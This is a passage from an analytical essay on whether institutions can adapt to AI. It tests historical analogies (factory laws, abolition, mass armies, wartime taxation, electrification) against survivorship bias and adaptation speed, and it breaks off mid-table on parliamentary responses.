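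The same method works for countries. The great powers of 1900 included the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia. (Austria-Hungary was another, but it broke up in 1918.) At the start of 1938, voters could remove the national government only in the United States, Britain and France, and most Black southerners in the United States could not vote. At the end of 2025, all seven countries except Russia were democracies, according to *Democracy Report 2026* by Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work with V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems.

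The success rate is therefore three in seven or six in seven, depending only on the date. The later date is not wrong, but using it alone counts the dictatorships as delays on the way to success, although millions of people died before they ended.

### Indian spinners and weavers

A list of great powers also leaves out the people they ruled. In 1900 India had about seven times as many inhabitants as Britain. The cotton mills eventually led to factory laws and unions for British workers, but they affected Indians very differently.

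In the mid-eighteenth century India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth. In the early nineteenth century Britain charged heavy duties on Indian cloth, while British cloth entered India at low duty. Imports grew from about 5 percent of the cloth Indians used in the 1830s to more than half by around 1880. Hand spinners, most of them women working at home, lost the most because they could not compete with cheap mill yarn.

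When Indians built their own mills, the colonial government did little to protect them. In 1896 it set the duty on imported cotton cloth at 3.5 percent and taxed cloth from Indian mills at the same rate, so the duty gave those mills no advantage. Lancashire's cotton towns, where many mill workers could now vote, had lobbied against protection for India. British workers' new political power made it harder for Indians to obtain the same kind of help.

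Historians disagree about how much Indians lost. Wars and political collapse had already damaged the textile trade in the eighteenth century. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy emphasizes that millions of handloom weavers stayed in business, partly by using cheap mill yarn, and Indian buyers benefited from cheaper cloth.

These disagreements are about welfare. The record on power is clearer, because Indian spinners and weavers could not vote for the Parliament that ultimately governed them. Indian adults could not all vote in a national election until 1951–52, more than 160 years after spinning factories became common in Britain. Indians had won independence partly by refusing to cooperate with British rule, including by boycotting British cloth. Anyone who studies the cotton industry only in Lancashire will miss this and count the industry as a success.

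### What happens when the failures count

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success from past results. If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, the rule puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely before the first attempt. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

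Suppose an optimist remembers seven cases, all of them successes: factory laws, social insurance, union rights, wider voting rights, railroad regulation, banking reform and radio licensing. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an 8/9, or 89 percent, chance that the next case will also succeed.

If we add five failures (the wars of religion after printing, fascism, Soviet rule, the disfranchisement of Black southerners and the treatment of Indian textile workers), the record becomes seven successes in twelve cases. Laplace's rule of succession then puts the chance of success in the next case at 8/14, or 57 percent. But even this estimate changes with small decisions about how to count.

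| Way of counting | Successes | Cases | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered successes only | 7 | 7 | 89% |
| All twelve cases | 7 | 12 | 57% |
| Fascism becomes three cases (Germany, Italy, Japan) | 7 | 14 | 50% |
| Social insurance becomes three cases (Germany, Britain, United States) | 9 | 14 | 63% |
| Railroad regulation counts as a failure, as it might have in 1950 | 6 | 12 | 50% |

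The cases are also not independent. Most of the successes come from Britain and the United States, and some helped cause others, as when working-class voters helped unions gain legal protection. If the seven successes amount to only two independent ones, the rule gives 3/4 instead of 8/9, even with no failures counted.

A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule assumes the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones, so it can't be used to show that AI is. Laplace recognized this limit when he used the rule to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that someone who understood why it rises would have much better grounds for confidence. Likewise, knowing what caused past reforms is a better guide than counting them.

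Adding more failures to the record would not solve this problem, because they too belong to the past. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophe scenarios to estimate the risks of advanced AI. These scenarios can include events without historical precedent, though a vivid scenario is not necessarily likely.

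### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Historians can correct survivorship bias by looking for the missing cases, but some catastrophes would have left nobody to look. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate the risk of events that could have prevented them from existing.

Their main example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. So only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. The real risk is 5.5 times as high as that record suggests.

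Thomas replies that survival is evidence of low risk, and that this cancels the supposed bias. If the chance of an eruption were 50 percent, people would have a 55 percent chance of surviving each million years and about a 0.25 percent chance of surviving ten million. If the chance were 10 percent, they would have about a 39 percent chance of surviving ten million. People who have gone ten million years without an eruption therefore have good reason to believe the lower rate. Thomas also imagines a Martian who would have survived to report the end of life on Earth. The Martian and the people on Earth now have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should make the same estimate.

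*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. A player who survives the first shot and must take another should keep the same gun. Players who follow this rule have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both shots, while players who switch have about one chance in 1,000. Survival is therefore evidence about which gun the player has, even though a dead player could not have learned anything. The essay concludes that the anthropic shadow appears only under doubtful assumptions, such as that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history.

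These objections are convincing, but they do not weaken the evidence from the history of popular power. Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument to hazards that could have destroyed the human species or its ancestors, whereas people who lose power usually survive and can leave a record of it. Handloom weavers described their poverty to a parliamentary committee, Black men in Alabama took the loss of their votes to the Supreme Court, and Soviet prisoners wrote memoirs. Observer selection might distort evidence about the risk that AI kills everyone, but the history of labor law and voting is poor evidence about that risk anyway.

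### Replies from optimists

Pessimists choose cases too. The five failures above include some of the worst events in modern history, which someone looking for trouble would naturally pick. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands also industrialized, and none of them produced its own dictatorship, though Germany occupied Denmark and the Netherlands in 1940. Adding these three countries to the twelve cases raises the estimate from 57 to 65 percent.

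Failures can also teach people what to do next. After the early Factory Acts achieved little, Parliament created paid inspectors. Nord and colleagues count 18 countries that are now becoming more democratic, 10 of which are reversing an earlier decline. But people can use such lessons only if they still have some power or manage to regain it, which for Indian spinners took until their grandchildren's generation.

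The best reply to the concern about selection is data covering nearly every country. By V-Dem's ratings, the number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016, then fell to 87 in 2025. The gain since 1900 is larger. In that year, New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections. Ordinary people therefore gained much more political power during a century of electricity, cars and broadcasting, though the end of colonial rule and the defeat of fascism contributed at least as much as any reform aimed at technology.

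The recent trend is less encouraging. V-Dem's main index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines free elections with checks on government and equal civil liberties, has declined. The size of the decline depends on whether every country counts equally or large ones count for more.

| What the average gives weight to | Peak | Fall from peak by 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as in 1995 |
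| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as in 1978 |
| Economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in more than 50 years |

Worldwide, 74 percent of people lived under autocracies in 2025, compared with 50 percent in 2005. India, which V-Dem no longer considers a democracy, strongly affects this figure. Nord and colleagues report that the United States lost its status as a "liberal democracy" in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years. They put its overall level of democracy back where it was in 1965, mainly because Congress and other institutions placed weaker limits on the president. The ratings for its elections remained stable.

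These ratings depend partly on experts' judgment. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a global decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become gloomier. V-Dem researchers dispute this. If the ratings are right, democracy for the average person peaked in 2003 and had fallen back to its 1978 level by 2025, so a test of the argument from past adaptation would have given a more favorable result in 2003 than in 2025.

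## What did the successful adaptations have in common?

Seven of the twelve cases were successes, but we can't use that to predict how societies will adapt to AI unless we know what caused them. The table compares the cases on seven conditions that might explain why some succeeded and others failed. "Divided elites" means that some powerful people stood to gain by helping, and a "capable state" is one that can enforce its own laws. The ratings describe the people each change harmed or threatened. In the failures, "partly" under leverage means that rulers or employers needed these people but could replace or coerce them.

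| Case | Leverage | Organization | Divided elites | Capable state | Visible harm | Time to experiment | Crisis or war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes** | | | | | | | |
| British factory laws, 1833 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| British union rights, 1871–1906 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| British voting rights, 1832–1928 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
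| British social insurance, 1906–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US railroad regulation, 1887–1910 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| US radio licensing, 1927 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US deposit insurance, 1933 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Failures** | | | | | | | |
| German wars of religion, 1525–1648 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
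| Indian textile workers, 1800s | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black southerners' loss of the vote, from 1890 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Soviet industrialization, 1928–33 | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Fascism in Germany, 1930–33 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

No condition separates the successes from the failures. Children in cotton mills and farmers who depended on a single railroad had no leverage, yet adaptation succeeded in both cases. It also succeeded for savers and radio listeners, who had almost no organization, while German workers lost despite having some of the strongest unions in Europe. Elites were divided in every success except radio, where the stations wanted rules, but they were also divided throughout the wars of religion, one of the failures. Four of the successes came without a crisis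 or war, and three of the failures came with one.

Every success had visible harm, some time to experiment, and a state that was at least partly capable, but so did most of the failures. The harm to handloom weavers was visible, since Parliament knew how little food they could afford. There was time to experiment in the American South, where Black southerners waited 75 years for a remedy. The Soviet state was capable enough to collect grain from starving villages.

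Twelve cases can't prove much. Suppose a condition has no effect but is present in 80 percent of cases. It will appear in all seven successes 21 percent of the time (0.8 to the seventh power). If someone checks seven unrelated conditions like this, the chance that at least one appears in every success is 81 percent. The ratings are also judgments that a historian could dispute.

The successes differ in what people gained. People with little leverage or organization mostly gained protection, such as shorter hours for children or insured savings. Those who gained lasting power of their own, through unions and votes, were organized and had at least some leverage. Farmers are a partial exception, because they already had votes to use against the railroads.

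### Railroads and the mass army

Leverage is easiest to measure in war, because governments record how many soldiers they need. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares the wartime army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000.

| Century | Average army | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
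| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railroads, armies had to take most of their food from the land they marched through. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could bring food and ammunition to millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them.

Onorato and colleagues looked for sudden changes in army size around three dates. After 1859, when France first made major use of railroads in a war, armies were about 2 million soldiers larger on average. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, they were about 1.2 million smaller. The researchers found no clear change after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. France raised about 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its earlier peak, but its 1918 army was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's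 largest. The final version of the study, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), also finds little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point.

Onorato and colleagues cite evidence against the idea that governments built railroads because they wanted large armies. Governments that expected war tended to take control of existing railroads, but with few exceptions they did not build more track. The British navy provides another check, since railroads could supply an army but not a fleet. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by a little over 150 percent and the army by more than 1,200 percent.

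The evidence that later weapons ended the mass army is weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears if the two world wars are left out. Countries may also have kept smaller armies because nuclear weapons made another world war less likely, or because they faced no enemy that required millions of soldiers.

### Did soldiers gain rights?

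A government that needs millions of soldiers has to draft people who once avoided service and keep them fighting. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites therefore began to provide public services and take less for themselves. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes their summary in its post *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*.

Some reforms fit this account. Britain introduced universal conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all men the vote two years later. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

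But military service often brought no such reward. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, but elections to its own parliament favored the rich until 1918. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919 the colonial government extended its power to imprison people without trial, and troops shot dead hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar. Soviet soldiers returned from the Second World War to a one-party state.

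Governments had reason to offer concessions to the people they drafted, but they could also rely on coercion or patriotism. Soldiers gained most where people could already organize and make demands. Democracy may have been a cause of mass mobilization as well as a result of it, since Onorato and colleagues find that democracies put a larger share of their people into uniform.

### Bargaining with taxpayers

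Rulers needed money for war long before they needed millions of men. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) compares European rulers to racketeers who sold protection, often from dangers they had created. To fight a rival, a king needed soldiers, food and money from his subjects. Collecting them required officials, courts and record keepers, and these made it easier to collect more. During the Napoleonic Wars, for instance, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income.

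When ordinary people resisted strongly enough, rulers who had not set out to share power conceded guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. These concessions limited what rulers could do later. Resistance worked much better when part of the ruling class joined it. Tudor monarchs survived several popular rebellions with little change to English institutions. The revolution that began in 1640 changed those institutions far more because many landowners also turned against Charles I.

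Tilly contrasts this history with that of many newer states, which got their weapons and training from foreign powers. Their armies never had to bargain with the population in the same way, and often overshadowed every other institution. Tilly calls the argument tentative and says it comes with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". The argument also explains the rights of taxpayers, mostly people with property, better than those of the poor.

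### Conscription and taxes on the rich

*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) compares countries that fought in the First World War with countries that stayed out, to test whether mass war made governments tax the rich more heavily. Scheve told Stanford News that no country taxed top incomes at more than 10 percent before 1914 (*Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*). Michigan Radio quotes the wartime changes from the study.

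| Country | Top income tax rate early in the war or when the tax began | Top rate at or soon after the war's end |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 77% |
| Canada | 21.9% | 72.5% |
| France | 2% | 50% |

Without mass war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing governments reliably led to large increases of this kind. This is evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which poor voters immediately tax the rich as much as they can.

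In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, Scheve and Stasavage attribute the tax increases to an argument about fairness. Governments drafted young men but not capital, and many owners profited from wartime orders. Britain's Labour Party therefore demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labor, and conservative parties had to give way to stay electable. The need for money does not explain the pattern, because the countries in the worst financial trouble did not tax the rich most. Democracies also raised these taxes much more than other countries that mobilized, so the vote mattered in combination with the draft.

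Soldiers did not always get this compensation. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, a study of up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) argue that the rich resist higher taxes in wartime because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. They found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent the increase.

The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez also finds that mass wars, rather than democracy, made income taxes more progressive, and that the effect outlasted the fighting (summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015). But it did not last indefinitely. In the twenty countries that Scheve and Stasavage studied, average government revenue grew from 20 percent of national output in 1950 to 43 percent by the end of the century, while top tax rates fell. As memories of the draft faded, supporters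 of high rates lost their most persuasive argument. Scheve expects future wars to rely on drones and professional soldiers, and does not expect high top rates to return.

### Does equality require violence?

The historian Walter Scheidel makes a broader claim in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017). He names four such events: mass-mobilization war, transformative revolution, state collapse and catastrophic plague.

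Workers' bargaining power can grow without any reform, as it did in England after the Black Death. The plague killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, leaving workers scarce. England's Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but they rose anyway. In much of eastern Europe, landlords instead forced peasants into serfdom over the following centuries. Scarcity raised the value of labor in both places, but workers gained only where they could refuse bad terms or leave.

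In *Wealth and History*, Waldenström (2024) argues that most wealth in Western countries once consisted of elite fortunes but now belongs largely to ordinary households, and that institutions that helped these households build wealth seem to have mattered most. Waldenström doubts that only war or progressive taxes can make wealth more equal for long. Unions may be another peaceful way to spread wealth, although American unions gained many of their members during the Second World War.

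Even if Scheidel is right about inequality, we can conclude little from that about popular power. The Bolsheviks took nearly everything from the rich, but they also closed the elected assembly within months of the revolution. Sweden extended the vote and built its welfare state without fighting in either world war, though revolution in neighboring countries frightened its conservatives.

### Abolition

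British abolition is the strongest evidence that people with little leverage can win. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire, freeing about 800,000 people. None of them could vote for Parliament, and the law treated them as property.

A moral campaign clearly contributed to British abolition. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and hundreds of thousands stopped buying West Indian sugar. In 1833 more than a million people signed petitions against slavery. Most of the signers could not vote, but members of Parliament could hardly ignore so many of their neighbors.

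In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain abolished slavery mainly because the sugar colonies were in decline and industrial capitalists no longer needed them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Drescher is more convincing about that ban. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that abolition cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for six decades. Williams's explanation is more plausible for the 1833 act abolishing slavery, when the planters were weaker and the Reform Act had just removed many of the seats they controlled.

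Enslaved people also fought slavery themselves. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, they revolted in 1791, defeated French, British and Spanish forces, and founded independent Haiti in 1804. As many as 60,000 people joined a revolt in Jamaica in December 1831. Troops and courts killed more than 500 of them, but the revolt convinced many people in Britain that keeping slavery would mean repeated bloodshed.

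Enslaved people had some leverage because planters needed their work and the government had to pay for soldiers to enforce it. But earlier revolts in British colonies had failed, and the petitions of 1792 did not end the slave trade that year. Campaigners in Britain used the revolts to argue for reform. Unlike enslaved people, they could organize legally, boycott sugar and, in some cases, vote.

The terms of abolition reflected who had influence. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. It also made most of the formerly enslaved people work for their former owners without wages for much of the week, until protests ended this in 1838. Property rules kept most freed Jamaicans from voting, and Jamaica held its first election in which all adults could vote in 1944.

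### Children and disabled people

Children had even less leverage than enslaved adults, but they had allies. Adult spinners relied on child assistants, so shortening the children's day was likely to shorten everyone's. Sympathy also helped. In 1842 an official report included drawings of children dragging coal through narrow tunnels, and within months Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground.

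Sympathy could achieve little without powerful allies or firm enforcement. In 1788, Parliament first restricted the use of small boys to clean chimneys. Master sweeps ignored that law and three later ones, and many householders preferred boys to brushes. The practice ended only after 1875, when Parliament required sweeps to get a yearly license from the police.

Disabled Americans won the right to equal treatment in federally funded programs in 1973, in a short clause that attracted little attention. Officials then delayed the rules needed to enforce it. In April 1977 more than a hundred protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks. The Black Panther Party brought them food, and the machinists' union helped some of them lobby in Washington. The government signed the rules before the end of the month. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended the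 ban on discrimination to most private employers and businesses. Its supporters in Congress included Bob Dole, who was disabled by a war wound, and Tom Harkin, whose brother was deaf.

These protesters could not shut down an industry, but they were well organized and had relatives and friends in every class and both parties. After the Supreme Court narrowed the Act's definition of disability, Congress broadened it in 2008.

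Nazi Germany shows what can happen when such a group's allies cannot speak freely. From 1939 doctors and officials murdered roughly 250,000 disabled people, whom the regime considered a burden because they could not work. Relatives complained, and Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from the pulpit. In August 1941 Hitler halted the gassing of patients because he needed public support for the war and did not want a conflict with Catholics. But doctors continued to kill patients by starvation and injection, which the public was less likely to notice.

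These groups sometimes made gains without leverage of their own, but most of their gains depended on allies with influence over the government. The allies, whose motives ranged from religious conviction to self-interest, usually won the groups protection rather than a share of power.

### Winning a right and keeping it

France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. When Napoleon tried to restore it in 1802, his troops succeeded in Guadeloupe, where slavery then lasted until 1848. They failed in Saint-Domingue, where the formerly enslaved population had a large army and could defend its legal right to freedom.

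Few rights depend directly on force. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. Americans aged 18 to 20 kept the vote they had gained during the Vietnam War. Once people can vote, parties compete for their support, and any politician who proposes to exclude them risks losing an election. High taxes on the rich had no such protection, and they fell after the wars that justified them.

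The survival of the vote is good evidence that a right can outlast some of the leverage that helped win it. It is weaker evidence that a right can outlast all of that leverage, because these governments still needed citizens as workers and taxpayers. Being needed doesn't always protect a right, either. Black southerners lost the vote even though landowners still depended on their work.

The evidence best supports the view that people win rights when they or their allies can organize enough pressure to make refusal damaging to the ruling group, and when part of that group sees an advantage in giving way. Leverage is one source of that pressure, and it matters most when people want power rather than protection. A crisis can speed up a decision in favor of either side. Only a capable state can enforce a new law.

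Keeping a right is less dramatic than winning it but takes more persistence. Someone has to notice when officials stop enforcing it or owners find a way around it, and must still be able to punish them. Savers with insured deposits can do this easily, but children cannot, and since 2021 several American states have loosened their child labor laws. In 2023, for example, Arkansas stopped requiring work permits for children under 16.

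## Is AI moving too fast for institutions to adapt?

Britain's early factory laws and the first U.S. federal railroad law worked badly, but lawmakers had decades to try again. If AI spreads much faster than machinery or railroads did, most of the change may be over before lawmakers produce a law that works.

Past institutions look faster or slower to adapt depending on the start and end dates chosen. The table gives two lengths for each of four adaptation lags, using different but defensible dates.

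| Case | Common dates | Lag | Other reasonable dates | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factories | Power loom, 1785, to Factory Act, 1833 | 48 years | Power looms spreading, 1820, to 1833 | 13 years |
| US railroads | First passenger lines, about 1830, to Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | 57 years | 30,000 miles of track, 1860, to Hepburn Act, 1906 | 46 years |
| US radio | First regular broadcasts, 1920, to Radio Act, 1927 | 7 years | Hoover stops assigning frequencies, July 1926, to February 1927 | 7 months |
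| US finance | Stock market crash, 1929, to reforms of 1933 | 4 years | Stock ticker, 1867, to 1933 | 66 years |

On the commonly used dates, the lags fall from about half a century to four years. But the four-year lag, for financial reform, is counted from a disaster, while the other three are counted from a new technology. If financial reform is counted from the stock ticker instead, it took longer than any of the others, so the shorter lag may not mean that governments have learned to respond faster.

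*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article about robots that use AI, divides the delay into three parts. Officials take time to see a harm, then to act on it, and the help takes time to reach people. In radio and banking the harm was obvious at once, which removed most of the first delay. The second was also short, because radio stations wanted rules and Congress already had banking bills to work from.

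AI's effects on work may be harder to see. In Liu's example, robots take over moving goods around a warehouse while workers keep picking and packing. Everyone keeps a job, so unemployment figures do not change, even if the warehouse later needs fewer hours of work.

Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four years have now passed, as long as Congress took after the crash.

### Why electric factories took forty years

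Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to unfold over decades, which would give even slow institutions time to respond. In a slide presentation, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes four stages between a new capability and its effect on society. He gives an example from software for each stage and suggests what limits its speed.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
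| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early use | People make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
| Adaptation | Developers tailor software to each customer | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that adaptation is the longest stage. Even if AI could write complex business software from a short request, he expects the industry would need decades to reorganize around it. Earlier stages can also depend on later ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the argument, contrasts the chess program AlphaZero, which surpassed every human after a few hours of playing itself, with self-driving cars, which have needed years of trials on real roads.

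Factory electrification is the standard example. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, reports that central power stations opened in 1881. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put some machines close to it, even if that meant carrying goods back and forth, as the History News Network explains. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they put a motor on every machine. They could then build light, single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and repair one section without stopping the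 rest.

Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Their old buildings still worked, and engineers had to learn the new designs one factory at a time. Manufacturing productivity growth finally rose in the 1920s, by about 5 percentage points compared with the previous decade, and David linked about half of that increase to the new motors.

AI could spread faster, because people can use it on computers and phones they already own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the view that very capable systems could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, which electric motors could not do. But David noted that companies might be slower to adapt to computers. Old mills eventually wore out and had to be replaced, but a company's data and routines don't, so nothing forces the company to redesign them.

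The argument also applies better to benefits than to harms. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can misuse AI without going through the slow process of adoption within an organization. A government may also be able to adopt AI to monitor its critics sooner than an economy can adopt it, since the government has to reorganize only one agency.

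### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI adds little while its total is small, but once it rivals the human total, total research effort grows at close to AI's rate.

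Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does 1, and AI's output grows tenfold every year. Total research effort rises from 101 units to 110 after one year, 200 after two, and 1,100 after three. Progress would rise less, because many discoveries depend on slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development.

To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had needed to decide within a day, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

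If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same path in less time. But people cannot think, talk or learn ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Schedules can be hard to shorten even in an emergency. In 2020, an advisory meeting on the first American Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the Food and Drug Administration must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

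If a century of technological change happened in a decade, the seven years Congress took to regulate radio would include seventy years' worth of change. A law might suit the problem that prompted it but still pass several generations of technology too late.

### What has happened by late 2026

People have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, and OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that diffusion depends on how long people use a tool and for what, as well as on whether they have access to it.

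Many people use AI only lightly at work. Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). In another study by Gallup and its partners, 28 percent said they used it at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, although the share exceeds 60 percent in computing and publishing.

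Frequent AI users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how much they collaborate. This resembles a factory that installed an electric motor but kept the old shafts. Measured productivity has not jumped. American output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) describes a survey of firms in four countries in which about 70 percent used AI, but more than 80 percent saw no effect on their employment or productivity.

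Research has changed much faster. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

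So far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most workplaces, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI can greatly speed up some kinds of research. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 view that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself looks weaker now, though people still supervise the work.

AI's effects could still grow large even though productivity figures are low. Electricity also barely showed up in the statistics twenty years after the first power stations. A growing gap between what AI can do and how people use it could make later adoption more sudden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years, while experts expect self-driving vehicles to still be limited in 2030. It concludes that rules may come too early if they are designed for rapid deployment, and may be inadequate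 if they assume slow adoption.

### Why speed matters even if the outcome is the same

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models two economies in which AI eventually displaces the same number of workers, but at different speeds. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in the slow economy and 4.4 years in the fast one. It follows an S-shaped curve in both. The share of the final level reached *t* years after the 10 percent mark is 1/(1 + 9e^(−kt)), where k is about 0.3 in the slow economy and 1 in the fast one.

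This formula can also be used to estimate how far adoption would spread while lawmakers prepared a response. The table gives the results if they start at 10 percent adoption and take four years, as Congress did after the crash, or seven, as it did with radio.

| Time from 10 to 90 percent | Adoption after 4 years | Adoption after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 years | 27% | 48% |
| 4.4 years | 86% | 99% |

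On the slow path, about half of the change is still to come when the law is in place, even if that takes seven years. On the fast path, most employers have already reorganized before the law is in place, even if it takes only four years.

Levy Yeyati's main concern is retraining. There are only enough teachers, training places and job counselors to help so many people at a time. Displacement peaks at about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year on the slow path and nearly 9 percent on the fast one, so the queue grows and workers wait longer. Wages also fall in the jobs that absorb many retrained workers at once. Some people give up and leave the labor force, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits. The share of displaced workers who leave for good is 8 percent on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast one.

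Employers have little reason to consider the queue of displaced workers. At the peak of the slower path, each additional displaced worker costs the others in the queue a total of 1.29 years of average earnings. The employer who replaced that worker pays none of this, so automating early can be profitable for a company but harmful overall. The faster path would be worthwhile only if AI raised labor productivity by a further 7.2 percent by the time adoption is complete, even after giving some value to the free time of people who stop working.

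These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Levy Yeyati chose the 8 percent figure to match data on displaced workers, and the model holds retraining capacity fixed, though a government could add places if it acted early enough.

### How fast governments are responding

Politicians have noticed AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied more than 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of the total, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent. These are the responses that speakers mentioned:

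| Response | Share of mentions |
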